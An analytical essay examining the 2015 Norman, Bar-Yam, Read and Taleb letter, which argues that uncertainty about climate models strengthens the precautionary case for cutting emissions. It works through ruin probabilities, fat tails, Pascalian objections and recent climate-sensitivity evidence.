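# Taleb and Read's argument that uncertainty about climate models strengthens the case for precaution

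## What the 2015 letter says and where it came from

In 2015 Joseph Norman, Yaneer Bar-Yam, Rupert Read and Nassim Nicholas Taleb argued that doubt about climate models is a reason to cut carbon dioxide emissions, though people more often treat it as a reason to wait. Their one-page letter, *Climate models and precautionary measures*, appeared in the American policy magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*. Taleb, who taught risk engineering at New York University, was known for *The Black Swan*, a book about rare events with enormous effects. Read, a philosopher, was then at the University of East Anglia. Norman and Bar-Yam worked at the New England Complex Systems Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts.

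Norman and colleagues describe a climate debate between people who trust the models and want measures against the damage they forecast, and people who distrust the models and see no reliable evidence of harm that would justify measures. Both sides assume that the case for action depends on how accurate the models are. Norman and colleagues instead ask, "what would the correct policy be if we had no reliable models?" Their answer is still to cut emissions. They argue that nobody gets a second try after a mistake that damages the whole planet, so ignorance about how the climate will respond is itself a reason to disturb it less.

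This is an application of the precautionary principle, a family of rules about acting before harm is proven. Governments adopted the best-known version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The signatories had in mind a stricter rule, which they had published a year earlier with the mathematician Raphael Douady in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014). That rule puts the burden of proof on anyone who proposes an action that might cause severe public harm. They must show with near-certainty that it is safe, and until they do, the action should not go ahead. The rule is reserved for harm that could spread through a whole system and end in total, irreversible ruin.

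### The article behind the letter

The letter responded to *Climate Models as Economic Guides* (2015), an article by Andrea Saltelli, Philip Stark, William Becker and Pawel Stano in the magazine's previous issue. They objected to false precision, above all in models that quantify the costs and benefits of climate policy. One report they criticised forecast violent crime and property prices for individual American counties up to 2100. They did not dispute that the climate is changing, and they wrote that theory and observation give strong reasons to act.

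Much of the article concerns error ranges. Climate scientists often estimate a model's uncertainty by comparing it with other teams' models and measuring how much the results differ. That works only if the teams make different mistakes, so that the errors tend to cancel. But the teams rely on similar physical approximations, similar algorithms and the same historical data, and all of them represent clouds and the methane cycle poorly. Models that share an error will agree with one another and still be wrong. Saltelli and colleagues conclude that the published ranges are lower bounds on the true uncertainty, and that nobody can defend an upper bound. The UK Met Office had already described its own estimate of structural error as a likely lower bound in its 2009 projections, which Saltelli and colleagues considered the state of the art.

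They add that 111 of the 114 models in an ensemble used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had failed to predict the slowdown in surface warming over the preceding fifteen years, although natural variation may explain part of the error. They also note that the usual range for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide, had stayed at 1.5 to 4.5°C through thirty years of research.

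They are more critical of the economics. When they allowed for all the uncertainties in Nicholas Stern's review, which urged early action, the estimated cost of climate damage became too uncertain to show whether action was urgent. They apply the same criticism to William Nordhaus, whose calculations favoured delay. They therefore accept policy simulation, where scholars run a model to learn something, but reject policy justification, where somebody uses the output as evidence for a particular measure.

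That leaves a policymaker with little to go on, as two statisticians, Luis Tenorio and Amanda Hering, complained in *Forum* (2015), the magazine's letters section. They wrote that the article proposes no other course of action and that paralysis would be unwise too. The letter from Norman and his co-signatories came last of the six replies there, under the heading "Climate model worries". They assume the harshest criticisms of the models are right and ask what would follow, without judging the models themselves, whereas Leonard Smith, a statistician, defended the basic physics in the same pages.

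They did not write the text solely as a reply. It was circulating by May 2015 as *Statement on Climate Models*, which Taleb posted on Facebook, and the version on the institute's website does not mention Saltelli. Taleb had held the view for years. After press reports that he doubted the human role in climate change, he wrote in a reply to *The Guardian* (2009) that people should keep pollutants out of the air "regardless of current expert opinion". He thought climate experts had missed long-term damage before, just as bank risk managers had.

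People sometimes wrongly credit Douady as a co-author of the letter. The New England Complex Systems Institute lists five authors for the 2014 paper and four for the letter. The confusion may come from Taleb's web page for the wider project, *The Precautionary Principle*, which links to both texts under all five names.

### The argument step by step

The letter is short enough to set out as six steps.

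1. Humanity has only one planet. Even a very unlikely risk becomes unacceptable when it affects everyone, because nobody can reverse a mistake on that scale.
2. Large alterations of the environment have no track record. They lead into territory where past statistics are no guide and the consequences could be large.
3. Harm grows faster than the dose. Some pollution is inevitable, but high quantities of any pollutant rapidly raise the risk of destabilising the climate.
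4. Society should therefore reduce carbon dioxide emissions, whatever the climate models say.
5. The burden of proof then shifts. Somebody must first show that the effect is large enough to matter. After that, those who deny the harm must prove its absence.
6. Uncertainty strengthens the case for precaution, and "may even constitute it".

The signatories argue briefly for the first step on the grounds that the harm would be irreversible. They move to this straight from the fact that the risk affects everyone, but global harm isn't always permanent. The damage to the ozone layer was worldwide, and it has begun to heal. The step requires harm that is both global and permanent. It also requires some limit on which improbable dangers count. The statistician William Briggs criticized the lack of such a limit in *Attack Of The Black Swans From Outer Space* (2015), where the same logic leads humanity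 to switch off its electricity and hide from hostile aliens.

For the second step they appeal to textbook decision theory, though they name no textbook. By their account, the theory makes policy depend at least as much on uncertainty about bad consequences as on known effects. This is fair as a general remark, since a sensible decision-maker considers more than the most likely outcome, but they do not discuss how much weight the uncertainty deserves.

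The third step rests on the words "it has been shown", again without a reference. The most likely source is a proof by Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*. They call a thing fragile if greater variability in whatever stresses it makes its worst outcomes worse. They prove that this kind of fragility is equivalent to a curved response, in which each further unit of stress does more damage than the last. The theorem applies to any object with such a response and includes no measurements of the climate.

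Taleb and colleagues give a more intuitive argument in the 2014 paper. A person who falls ten metres suffers more than ten times the injury of someone who falls one metre. A coffee cup on a table survives millions of small earthquakes but breaks in a single big one. If each tremor damaged the cup in proportion to the tremor's strength, the small ones would have destroyed it long ago. So anything that has lasted must withstand small shocks and suffer disproportionately from large ones. This is a decent reason to expect harm to accelerate in a system as old as the climate, but it doesn't show where the acceleration starts or how close present emissions are to that point.

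The argument depends most on its fifth step, which has the least support. On whether the effect is large enough, the signatories write only "Once this is shown, and it has been", and they give no figure or source. Their wording is also ambiguous. "The scale of the effect" could mean how much people have changed the atmosphere, which carbon dioxide measurements show without a model. It could also mean how much harm the change could do, and estimating that requires a theory of how the climate responds.

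Read later accepted some of this. In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, a chapter that develops the same argument, he writes that if models are unreliable, things may turn out much less bad than expected, or worse. He agrees that models can help show that the potential damage is large. In a note he concedes that the inference fails if the model is "total rubbish", for instance if there were no good reason to believe in the greenhouse effect. He thinks few sceptics would go that far, since they would then struggle to explain why the Earth's surface is warmer than the Moon's. The fourth step is therefore more modest than it sounds, because "whatever the models say" covers the detailed forecasts but not the basic physics that gives us reason to worry about carbon dioxide.

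The same concession bears on the last step, which conflates two claims. The moderate claim is that uncertainty adds to a case that already has some basis, and the extreme claim is that uncertainty is the whole case. The extreme claim is hard to reconcile with the fifth step, which requires a demonstration before the burden shifts, and with Read's insistence that precaution applies only to threats people have some ground to believe in. The moderate claim is the one worth testing, but the letter does not derive it. The signatories relied instead on their earlier work, where a calculation links a wider spread of outcomes to a higher probability of ruin.

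### What the letter takes from the 2014 paper

The letter relies throughout on the idea of ruin, though it never uses the word. Taleb and colleagues distinguish harm, a loss from which a system can recover, however painful, from ruin, a loss from which it cannot. Their stock example of ruin is a gambler who loses an entire fortune and can no longer bet. The ruin threshold is the level of loss beyond which recovery is impossible. In mathematical terms they call it an absorbing barrier, because a process that reaches it stops there, even if gains would have followed. When the signatories write that a complex system pushed too far "will not come back", they are describing this threshold.

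Ruin calls for separate treatment partly because small chances of it add up. If each exposure carries a probability *p* of ruin, and the exposures are independent, the chance of ruin at some point in *n* exposures is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With the paper's example of a one in ten thousand risk per exposure, the cumulative probability of ruin is about 63 per cent after ten thousand exposures and 99 per cent after some 46,000. A risk that looks reasonable to take once will therefore almost certainly lead to ruin if taken enough times. This assumes that the danger never falls. A society that learned to make each exposure sufficiently safer than the last could keep the cumulative probability from approaching 100 per cent.

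The authors' other reason concerns cost-benefit analysis, which multiplies each gain and loss by its probability and compares the totals. They measure harm as destruction added up over the time it lasts. Ruin lasts forever, so they count it as infinite, and an infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. No finite benefit can outweigh it. But this arithmetic cannot rank such dangers, because it gives the same result for a probability of one in ten as for one in a trillion. The authors therefore need another way to decide which dangers call for precaution.

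They find it in the shape of the risk. Where a distribution has thin tails, extreme outcomes are so rare that they hardly affect the total. Human weight is like this, since no single person weighs as much as ten average adults. Where it has fat tails, a single extreme can dominate everything else, as with wealth, where one person can own more than the poorest two billion. The paper's formal boundary between the two uses a pair of independent draws, *X*₁ and *X*₂, from the same distribution of positive quantities. The tails count as fat if, as *x* grows,

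P(*X*₁ + *X*₂ > *x*) / P(*X*₁ > *x*) → 2.

When losses are fat-tailed and the sum of two of them is enormous, it is almost always because one was enormous by itself. The authors trace fat tails to interdependence. Connected accidents can set each other off, as bank failures did in 2008, whereas independent local ones tend to average out.

The second test is whether the damage stays local or spreads through the whole system. Together, the two tests give four cases, and the precautionary principle applies to one of them.

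| | Local exposure | Systemic exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | Safe | Safe, with calculated risks |
| Fat tails | Safe, with rigorous risk management | Precautionary principle applies |

The paper mainly illustrates the precautionary principle by contrasting nuclear power with genetically modified crops. A reactor accident can do great damage, but Taleb and colleagues hold that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can handle small-scale nuclear power because the damage stays local and researchers have studied it at length. They would apply the principle to nuclear power only if it were used on a scale large enough that the threat was no longer local. They apply it to modified crops at any scale because the plants can spread and cross with wild relatives, nobody could then separate the two, and such crops already pervade the food supply. Many biologists reject that classification, but the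 contrast shows that the test depends on how far the damage could spread rather than on the size of the worst local accident.

The risk from carbon dioxide resembles that of nuclear power more than that of genetically modified crops. A gene that copies itself could in principle do systemic damage from a small start, but the authors say explicitly that small amounts of pollution do not call for the precautionary principle. The letter therefore needs its third step, because a pollutant's risk becomes systemic only when the quantity is large enough.

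The signatories justify putting climate change in that column by saying that there is one planet and that the climate is integral to the biosphere. Judith Curry, a climate scientist, had already questioned this placement in March 2015, when she asked in a discussion of the 2014 paper whether climate change is a local or a global threat. The table also requires fat tails, which the letter does not mention.

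## Working out whether more uncertainty means a higher chance of ruin

Taleb and colleagues present the calculation behind the letter in a few paragraphs and two graphs in the 2014 paper. They argue that anyone who doubts a model should allow for a wider range of outcomes than it predicts, and that a wider range extends further past the ruin threshold. They plot the result but don't give the formula for the chance of ruin, which is short, and without it it's hard to see when the conclusion holds.

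Suppose the expected outcome lies a distance *d* on the safe side of the threshold, and the spread of possible outcomes around it is *s*. If the distribution keeps its shape as it widens, then

chance of ruin = F(−*d*/*s*),

where F(*z*) is the probability that a distribution of the same shape, with its centre at 0 and a spread of 1, gives a value below *z*. Only the ratio *d*/*s* matters, so doubling the spread has the same effect as halving the distance. Taleb and colleagues use this ratio in one of their graphs, under its name from finance, the information ratio: expected benefit divided by uncertainty.

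The table gives the chance of ruin for two distances and two spreads, both measured in arbitrary units. The normal distribution is the bell curve, with thin tails. The Cauchy distribution has a similar hump but very fat tails.

| Distance to threshold | Spread | Chance of ruin, normal | Chance of ruin, Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.00003% | 6% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.6% | 12% |
| 2 | 1 | 2% | 15% |
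| 2 | 2 | 16% | 25% |

At distance 5, doubling the spread takes the normal distribution from about 3 in 10 million to 0.6 per cent, and the Cauchy from 6 to 12 per cent. (The two columns measure spread differently. Extreme values are so common under a Cauchy distribution that it has no average and no standard deviation. Its centre is therefore the median, and its spread is the distance on either side that takes in half the outcomes.)

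Doubt about a model can raise the chance of ruin even if the model is equally likely to be wrong in either direction. Read grants the obvious objection that the model may overstate the risk, and so do Read and Burnham in *Risky Business*, an essay for a philosophy blog, where they add that the risks may "symmetrically" be greater than people think. Take the normal distribution with distance 5 and spread 1, and suppose the model may have misplaced the expected outcome by two units, with equal odds of either direction. If the true distance is 7, the chance of ruin falls from 3 in 10 million to practically nothing. If it is 3, the chance rises to 0.13 per cent. The average of the two is about 0.07 per cent, more than 2,000 times the original figure. The core of the letter's argument is therefore sound, because the risk was already so small that an error in one direction could hardly reduce it,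 while an error in the other could raise it a great deal.

### Thin tails and distant thresholds

Taleb and colleagues add that extra uncertainty matters far more when tails are fat, and is harmless when they are thin. In their thin-tailed example, the chance of ruin rises ten-billion-fold, from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰, but is still too small to worry about.

Those numbers imply a very distant threshold and very little extra doubt. Under a normal distribution, a chance of 10⁻⁴⁰ puts ruin about 13 spreads away from the expected outcome, and widening the spread by 16 per cent is enough to raise the chance to 10⁻³⁰. Doubling the spread raises it to about 1.5 in 100 billion, and quadrupling it to roughly 1 in 2,300, which is no longer benign if civilisation is at stake. Thin tails give no protection when the threshold is close. If ruin is two spreads away, doubling the spread adds 14 percentage points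 to its chance under the normal distribution and only 10 under the Cauchy.

So the direction of the effect doesn't depend on fat tails. Fat tails help the letter's argument by keeping the chance of ruin from becoming negligible when the threshold is far away. But even without them, nobody can dismiss extra uncertainty just by showing that the tails are thin. They would also have to show that the threshold is many spreads away, which is hard for someone who distrusts the model.

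Fattening the tails is also different from widening the whole distribution, as Taleb explained to the podcast host Joseph Walker in *Nassim Taleb — Meditations on Extremistan*. About 68 per cent of a normal distribution lies within one standard deviation of the average. If the tails get fatter while the standard deviation stays the same, rare extremes account for more of the variation and that share rises, so the chance of passing a nearby threshold falls. For example, replacing the normal with a common fat-tailed curve, Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation, cuts the chance of ruin at a threshold one standard deviation away from 16 to 9 per cent. At five standard deviations, it raises the chance from 3 in 10 million to about 1 in 600. If a model underrates extremes, that is therefore a reason for caution about distant thresholds, and possibly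 a reason for relief about near ones.

### When more doubt lowers the chance of ruin

In a graph caption in the 2014 paper, Taleb and colleagues assume that the uncertainty changes while the expected benefit stays fixed, which statisticians call a mean-preserving change. The letter leaves this assumption out. But people who distrust a model often think it is wrong in a particular direction. Someone who believes that climate models exaggerate warming, for example, also believes that the expected outcome is further from the threshold than the models predict.

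Suppose this kind of doubt moves the expected outcome from distance 5 to distance 7. The chance of ruin rises only if the spread grows from 1 to more than 1.4, because 7 divided by 1.4 is 5, the original ratio of distance to spread. If the spread grows to only 1.2, the chance under a normal distribution falls from 3 in 10 million to 3 in a billion, even though the person is less certain than before. In general, the chance of ruin rises only if the spread grows by a larger proportion than the distance.

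To shift the expected outcome, sceptics still need evidence about which way the model errs, and once they have it they are relying on a model of their own. The letter's argument works well against sceptics who say that nobody knows what the climate will do, but it fails against those who claim to know that it will change less than the models predict, a dispute that only evidence can settle.

The inference also reverses when the model already predicts ruin. If the expected outcome lies one unit past the threshold, a normal distribution with a spread of 1 gives an 84 per cent chance of ruin. Widening the spread to 3 lowers the chance to 63 per cent, because more of the distribution then falls on the safe side. Widening any symmetrical distribution without moving its centre pushes the chance towards 50 per cent, so the chance rises if the model predicts safety and falls if it predicts ruin.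 Read overlooks this when he claims that action is more urgent where scientists lack certainty than where they have it. If they were certain that ruin lay ahead, the case for changing course would be about as strong as it could be, and doubt would mean a lower chance of ruin.

A higher chance of ruin also doesn't automatically strengthen the case for acting, which depends on how much the action lowers that chance. Suppose outcomes follow a normal distribution, and a measure moves the expected outcome from 5 units away from ruin to 6. With a spread (standard deviation) of 1, the measure removes a risk of about 3 in 10 million. It removes half a percentage point with a spread of 2, and more than four points with a spread of 5. But with a spread of 20 it removes less than two points, because outcomes then vary so widely that one unit makes little difference. For small measures, the benefit peaks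 when the spread is about equal to the distance from ruin. Read accepts an extreme version of this in a note, saying that the precautionary principle would not apply to an asteroid storm too vast for humans to resist.

### Repeated exposure

The 2014 paper also contains arguments for caution that do not depend on the spread and are easy to confuse with the ruin calculation. One is that small risks of ruin add up when people keep taking them, which Taleb illustrated to Walker with cigarettes. The pleasure of one cigarette may well outweigh its risk, but hardly anybody smokes just one, so the habit should be judged as a whole. Read and Burnham go further and call ruin a statistical certainty if the ruinous action continues.

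This is a good reason to avoid habits that carry a risk of ruin, but it has nothing to do with model uncertainty. It applies just as well to a roulette wheel with known odds. Uncertainty about the odds weakens it. Suppose that instead of a known 1 in 10,000, there is an even chance that the risk is 2 in 10,000 or zero. The average is the same, but the chance of ruin after 10,000 exposures drops from 63 to 43 per cent. It drops because ruin can happen only once, so over that many exposures doubling the risk less than doubles the chance of ruin, while a risk of zero removes that chance entirely.

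Survival is evidence in the second case, too, because a long run without disaster makes it more likely that the risk was zero all along. Taleb and colleagues warn against concluding this from a few lucky trials, which they compare to calling Russian roulette safe because the last player lived. They are right about small samples, but they accept the inference for very large ones. They treat ordinary natural variation as practically free of ruin because the Earth has survived trillions of such events.

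### Harm that grows faster than its cause

Another argument does not depend on a threshold. If each further degree of warming does more damage than the last, uncertainty raises the average damage even when it leaves the average warming unchanged. Suppose damage equals warming squared. If warming is certain to be 3 degrees, the damage is 9 units. If it is equally likely to be 1.5 or 4.5 degrees, the damage is either 2.25 or 20.25 units, which averages 11.25. The average is higher because the hotter outcome adds more damage than the cooler one avoids. Under this damage rule, average damage always equals the square of the expected warming plus the square of the standard deviation, here 9 plus 2.25.

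Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014) applied this reasoning to climate sensitivity in *Scientific uncertainty and climate change*. They found that greater uncertainty necessarily goes with greater expected damage if the damage curve bends upwards, whatever anyone's attitude to risk. In the second part of the paper, they simulated many randomly drawn climates and found that greater uncertainty also makes efforts to keep warming below a target such as 2°C more likely to fail. This second result has the same structure as the ruin calculation, with the target in place of the threshold.

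This argument requires the least belief of any of them, because it doesn't depend on climate change being able to end civilisation. It still depends on the condition about the expected outcome. If doubt lowers the expected warming to 2.5 degrees and leaves the possible error at 1.5 degrees either way, the average damage is 8.5 units, less than the 9 units from a certain 3 degrees. The damage curve must also keep bending upwards over the whole range of possible warming, which it cannot do past the point of total destruction because there is nothing left to damage.

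Greater expected damage also doesn't settle how much to do now. In *Policymaking for Posterity* (2008), the economists Lawrence Summers and Richard Zeckhauser conclude that, because people will learn more over time, greater uncertainty about damage could either raise or lower the best level of present effort. There is some case for waiting if money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered and better knowledge is coming soon, but the case for cutting early is stronger if the emissions themselves can't be reversed.

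### Infinite harm and Pascal's wager

If ruin is infinitely bad, all of this arithmetic is pointless. Any chance of ruin above zero would outweigh every finite gain, so the amount of uncertainty would stop mattering once there was any. Taleb and colleagues accept this in one place, where they apply the precautionary principle to any danger that could become worldwide, however likely it is and whether or not anyone knows the odds. Yet they also hold that more scepticism calls for more precaution, and that a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ruin is "not quite worrisome". If ruin were infinitely bad, that chance would be as worrying as a chance of one in two, so the ruin calculation and the claim that ruin is infinitely bad cannot both be the reason for caution.

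Critics objected early on to the infinite cost assigned to ruin. Steven Novella, a neurologist who blogs about science, called the mathematics rigorous but too absolute in *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014). He said he would accept a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating a black hole that would swallow the Earth in exchange for a fusion experiment that could give the world cheap, clean power. That risk amounts to less than a hundredth of one expected death in a population of eight billion, leaving aside future generations. Novella otherwise agreed that tolerance for such risks should be close to zero.

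A reader of the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog objected that the 2014 paper gives no real argument that the loss from ruin is infinite. If each life has a finite value and the universe will only ever hold a finite number of lives, the loss from extinction is enormous but finite. Summers and Zeckhauser likewise deny that human extinction merits infinite negative weight. The paper does give a reason, which is that ruin lasts forever, but this makes the loss infinite only if the future it destroys would have gone on forever with undiminished value.

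Even if the loss were infinite, that would not show which policy to choose. Another reader of Gelman's blog joked that the "original name" of the precautionary principle was Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that one should try to believe in God because even a small chance of eternal bliss outweighs any earthly sacrifice. Philosophers have long replied that other gods are possible and that some might punish Pascal's believers, so every choice carries some chance of infinite reward and of infinite punishment. *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, a workshop paper by Rendall (2017), applies this reply to climate policy. High emissions might cause a catastrophe, but cutting them might conceivably cause a worldwide depression, the rise of militarist governments and a nuclear war, an example Rendall takes from the philosopher Neil Manson. This is far-fetched, but its probability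 is above zero, so cutting emissions also has an infinite expected loss. Alan Forrester's *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper* makes a less fanciful version of the point. Following the physicist David Deutsch, Forrester argues that existing knowledge may contain errors that could destroy civilisation, and that a society that stops innovating may fail to discover them in time.

Read's reply, the best from the authors' side, is that the precautionary principle covers only threats that people have some ground to believe in. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, he argues that a doubt needs grounds just as a belief does, so nobody has to guard against his example of a vengeful Giant Pumpkin. He admits that no formula separates mad threats from credible ones, but thinks none is needed because the distinction is more basic than any calculation. When a remedy is itself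 dangerous, Read denies that people must choose between two courses that both risk disaster, and tells them to look for a safer third.

This answers the pumpkin example. It helps less with Novella's experiment, where the physics might give a real reason to assign a tiny probability, and where people can't always find a safer third option. It also gives up the advantage of an infinite cost, which was that nobody had to estimate probabilities, since calling a threat credible means judging that its probability is high enough to consider.

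Elizabeth Jackson and Andrew Rogers think Pascal's reasoning can survive its critics. They argue that the objection from other gods is a formal problem, not a substantive one, and conclude that infinite consequences deserve special attention. The natural repair is to choose the option least likely to lead to the infinite loss. That would restore the ruin calculation, and with it the importance of uncertainty. But it would also require a society to give up any finite benefit for the slightest reduction in the chance of that loss, even from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻⁴⁰.

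Rendall prefers to treat the loss as huge but finite. Probabilities then matter again, and they differ between the two sides of the climate question, because there is a well-understood mechanism by which higher concentrations of greenhouse gases do harm and no comparable one by which emissions cuts lead to nuclear war. Very large finite stakes still raise a milder form of the problem with infinite stakes. In Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so large that even a minuscule chance of honesty seems to justify handing it over. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, reply with "many muggers", modelled on the many gods. The stranger's offer is only one of countless remote possibilities, and others may give you reason to refuse. The same reply would rule out most far-fetched catastrophes as grounds for action,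 but not those for which the evidence favours one side.

If losses are finite, we can state how much uncertainty justifies caution. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) gives one rule for this, building on work by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin. The rule compares a safe option with one that looks better across all the outcomes people can list but is open to unpleasant surprises. It favours the safe option if the weight on unlisted outcomes, multiplied by the extra loss the other option could cause there, exceeds that option's advantage among the listed ones. If the advantage is 10 and the extra loss is 1,000, the weight on unlisted outcomes must be more than 1 per cent to justify the safe option. This supports the letter's claim that more uncertainty favours caution, but anyone using the rule has to defend a figure for the weight and a limit to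 the loss.

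## Checking whether climate change meets the conditions and what measures follow

### Ruin or recoverable harm

Curry's main disagreement with the 2014 paper is also about how large the loss could be. She accepts much of its framework but doubts that it applies to global warming. Carbon dioxide acts on the whole planet, but the warming is uneven, and she expects some regions to gain while others lose. She therefore sees climate risk as a collection of regional risks that do not add up to ruin. She also asks how long "forever" is. A future ice age might do more harm than a tripling of carbon dioxide, but its ice sheets would eventually retreat.

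Recovery on that timescale would come too late for any existing society. The risk from regional damage depends heavily on whether the regions fail together. Suppose ten farming regions each face a 10 per cent chance of a failed harvest. The chance of losing all ten at once is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10 per cent if a single cause drives them all. Taleb and colleagues note that gas, ash and dust from eruptions and meteorite strikes may have caused mass extinctions by travelling through the atmosphere. Regional damage can therefore become global, but that doesn't prove it would be ruinous, since a world that loses ten harvests may recover.

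The evidence for irreversible change is stronger than the evidence for ruin. Much of it concerns tipping points, levels of warming beyond which part of the climate system shifts to a new state and does not easily return. In its 2021 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change found limited evidence that sustained warming of 2 to 3°C would irreversibly melt nearly all of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets over several thousand years. It also had medium confidence that the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC), which carries warm water north, would not collapse abruptly before 2100. Real Zero's *Observational constraints project a ~50% AMOC weakening* gives a newer projection that the circulation will lose about half its strength by the end of the century, which would be a very large change but not a collapse.

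In the 2014 paper, Taleb and colleagues apply the term "ruin" to the complete destruction of "a system or an irreplaceable aspect of a system". An ice sheet is arguably an irreplaceable aspect of the climate, so on this broad reading such losses count as ruin and climate change qualifies. But people could reasonably weigh the loss of an ice sheet against other things. Only ruin in the narrow sense, the end of civilisation or of most life, could justify overriding every other consideration. The evidence that warming is likely to end that way is thin, though nobody has ruled it out.

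Fabius Maximus' *Nassim Nicholas Taleb warns us about climate change* (2016), by the editor of a public affairs website, raises a different objection. Small risks add up to near-certain ruin only if people keep taking them, and the era of heavy emissions is short. It began around the Second World War, and the editor expects that it will almost certainly end before 2100 as birth rates fall, energy efficiency improves and new sources replace fossil fuels. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 adds up to less than 1 per cent between 2015 and 2100.

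But the danger continues after the emissions end. Berger and Marinacci (2017), in *Model Uncertainty in Climate Change Economics*, reproduce a result by the climate scientist Damon Matthews and colleagues, who found that the warming from a pulse of carbon dioxide stays roughly constant for decades to centuries. If the extra risk lasted a thousand years, the same yearly figure would add up to nearly 10 per cent. Yearly risks also describe the problem poorly, because the climate's response to carbon dioxide is a single unknown quantity that doesn't change from year to year. The strength of that response determines whether the danger is high or low throughout. This makes high emissions more like one large gamble than a series of small ones. The objection therefore defeats the argument from repeated exposure but not the ruin calculation, which needs only one exposure.

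### Grounds for concern apart from detailed models

Briggs thinks Norman and colleagues conceded their case when they set the models aside. If the theory of catastrophic warming were true, he argues, the models would have worked. He says they predicted too much warming and concludes that the theory is false. In his view, that leaves only the logical possibility that carbon dioxide might do something terrible, and he sees no more reason to act on that than to hide from hostile aliens.

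The first part of this is a mistake about what a failed forecast shows. A climate model combines the greenhouse effect with many other assumptions, such as those about clouds, oceans and mountains. A wrong forecast shows that something in the combination is wrong, but not which part. In a letter to *Issues in Science and Technology*, Leonard Smith gave the example that the standard models of the time made the Andes two kilometres too short, for purely technological reasons. This error spoils simulations of the weather but has no bearing on whether carbon dioxide traps heat. Smith also used the comparison of a train speeding towards an obstacle somewhere on the track. If the obstacle is big enough, anyone can predict that the train will derail, though nobody can work out where each carriage will come to rest.

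Smith did not defend the models' details, and he pointed out that the climate panel itself had allowed a 10 to 34 per cent chance that warming late this century would fall outside the range of its main simulations. But he held that Syukuro Manabe's basic calculations of the effect of greenhouse gases, made in the 1960s, would stand even if the simulations proved wrong.

The slowdown in warming that counted against the models has also ended. According to Carbon Brief's *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, reveals study*, Foster and Rahmstorf (2026) found recent warming of 0.34 to 0.42°C per decade in five temperature records, with the acceleration starting in 2013 or 2014. Briggs was writing in 2015, soon after it began. The new figures don't show that every model was right, but they remove his main evidence that the theory had failed.

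There is also evidence from the distant past. *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st century warming* (Cooper, 2026) describes a warm period about three million years ago, the last time the air held about as much carbon dioxide as it does now. Earlier assessments put the planet roughly 3°C warmer then than before industrialisation. Scientists infer such temperatures from indirect traces, which is a source of error, but a different one from those that affect forecasts.

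The 2014 paper does not quite answer Briggs's example of the aliens. Taleb and colleagues dismiss the Loch Ness monster because it could harm only people near Loch Ness, but Briggs's aliens, who track household electronics, would harm everyone. Read's distinction between a real possibility and a merely logical one is a better answer. He compares the climate to a volcano that might erupt, where people know that a pollutant they are discharging is disturbing it, though they may not know how likely or how bad an eruption would be. For carbon dioxide there is a measured increase, a known mechanism and a geological precedent, while there is no such evidence for the aliens.

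Briggs makes a better point when he argues that we are also ignorant about the remedy. Nobody knows exactly what a worldwide limit on carbon dioxide would do, he writes, so the precautionary principle could equally justify emitting more. But the two options differ in their effects on the climate. Lower emissions would at first only slow the rise in carbon dioxide. Even a complete stop would leave the air closer to conditions that people have already lived through, while higher emissions would take it further from them. This reply doesn't cover the economic effects of the cuts, which Briggs fears most.

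### How likely extreme warming now looks

The chance of extreme warming depends heavily on climate sensitivity. Fabius Maximus quotes the panel's 2013 report as giving a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C and calling values above 6°C very unlikely. The panel uses "likely" for a chance of at least 66 per cent and "very unlikely" for a chance of at most 10 per cent. The range was wide partly because different methods gave different results. Skeptical Science explains that estimates from the historical temperature record centred on about 2°C, while models and studies of physical processes supported the upper end.

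By 2021 the panel had narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C. Its very likely range, which has at least a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value, was 2 to 5°C. It reached these figures even though the newest models disagreed with one another more than the previous generation had. The panel had therefore lowered the upper end. It had earlier given a chance of up to 10 per cent that the value was above 6°C, and it now gave a chance of about 5 per cent that it was above 5°C. It was less sure of this upper limit than of the lower one.

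Recent work has not lowered the upper end any further, and most of it is evidence against the low values. Myhre, in *Constraints on low climate sensitivity models*, reports that the observed trend in the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy the planet absorbs and the energy it gives off, may be hard to reconcile with low-sensitivity models. Wilson Kemsley, Nowack and Ceppi (2026), in *Recent cloud controlling factor analyses indicate higher climate sensitivity*, used cloud observations and found evidence of higher sensitivity, although the size of the shift depends substantially on the method. Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, studied a related quantity, the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled but the oceans have not yet fully warmed in response. They found slightly higher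 central values after adding the record years 2023 and 2024.

Ruling out low estimates of warming reduces the uncertainty but raises the expected warming. The chance of passing a dangerous threshold can therefore rise as scientists become more certain, so better science does not necessarily weaken the case for emissions cuts.

None of these ranges shows how fat the tail is, because they stop where the tail begins. In *A Precautionary Tale of Uncertain Tail Fattening*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2012) tried to estimate the tail itself. He started from a survey in which 14 climate scientists each gave two values for climate sensitivity, one they thought had a 25 per cent chance of being exceeded and one they thought had a 5 per cent chance. A wider gap between the two values means that the scientist thought the probability falls more slowly in the tail. The gap was 0.6°C for one scientist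 and 4°C for another, and the average was 1.8°C.

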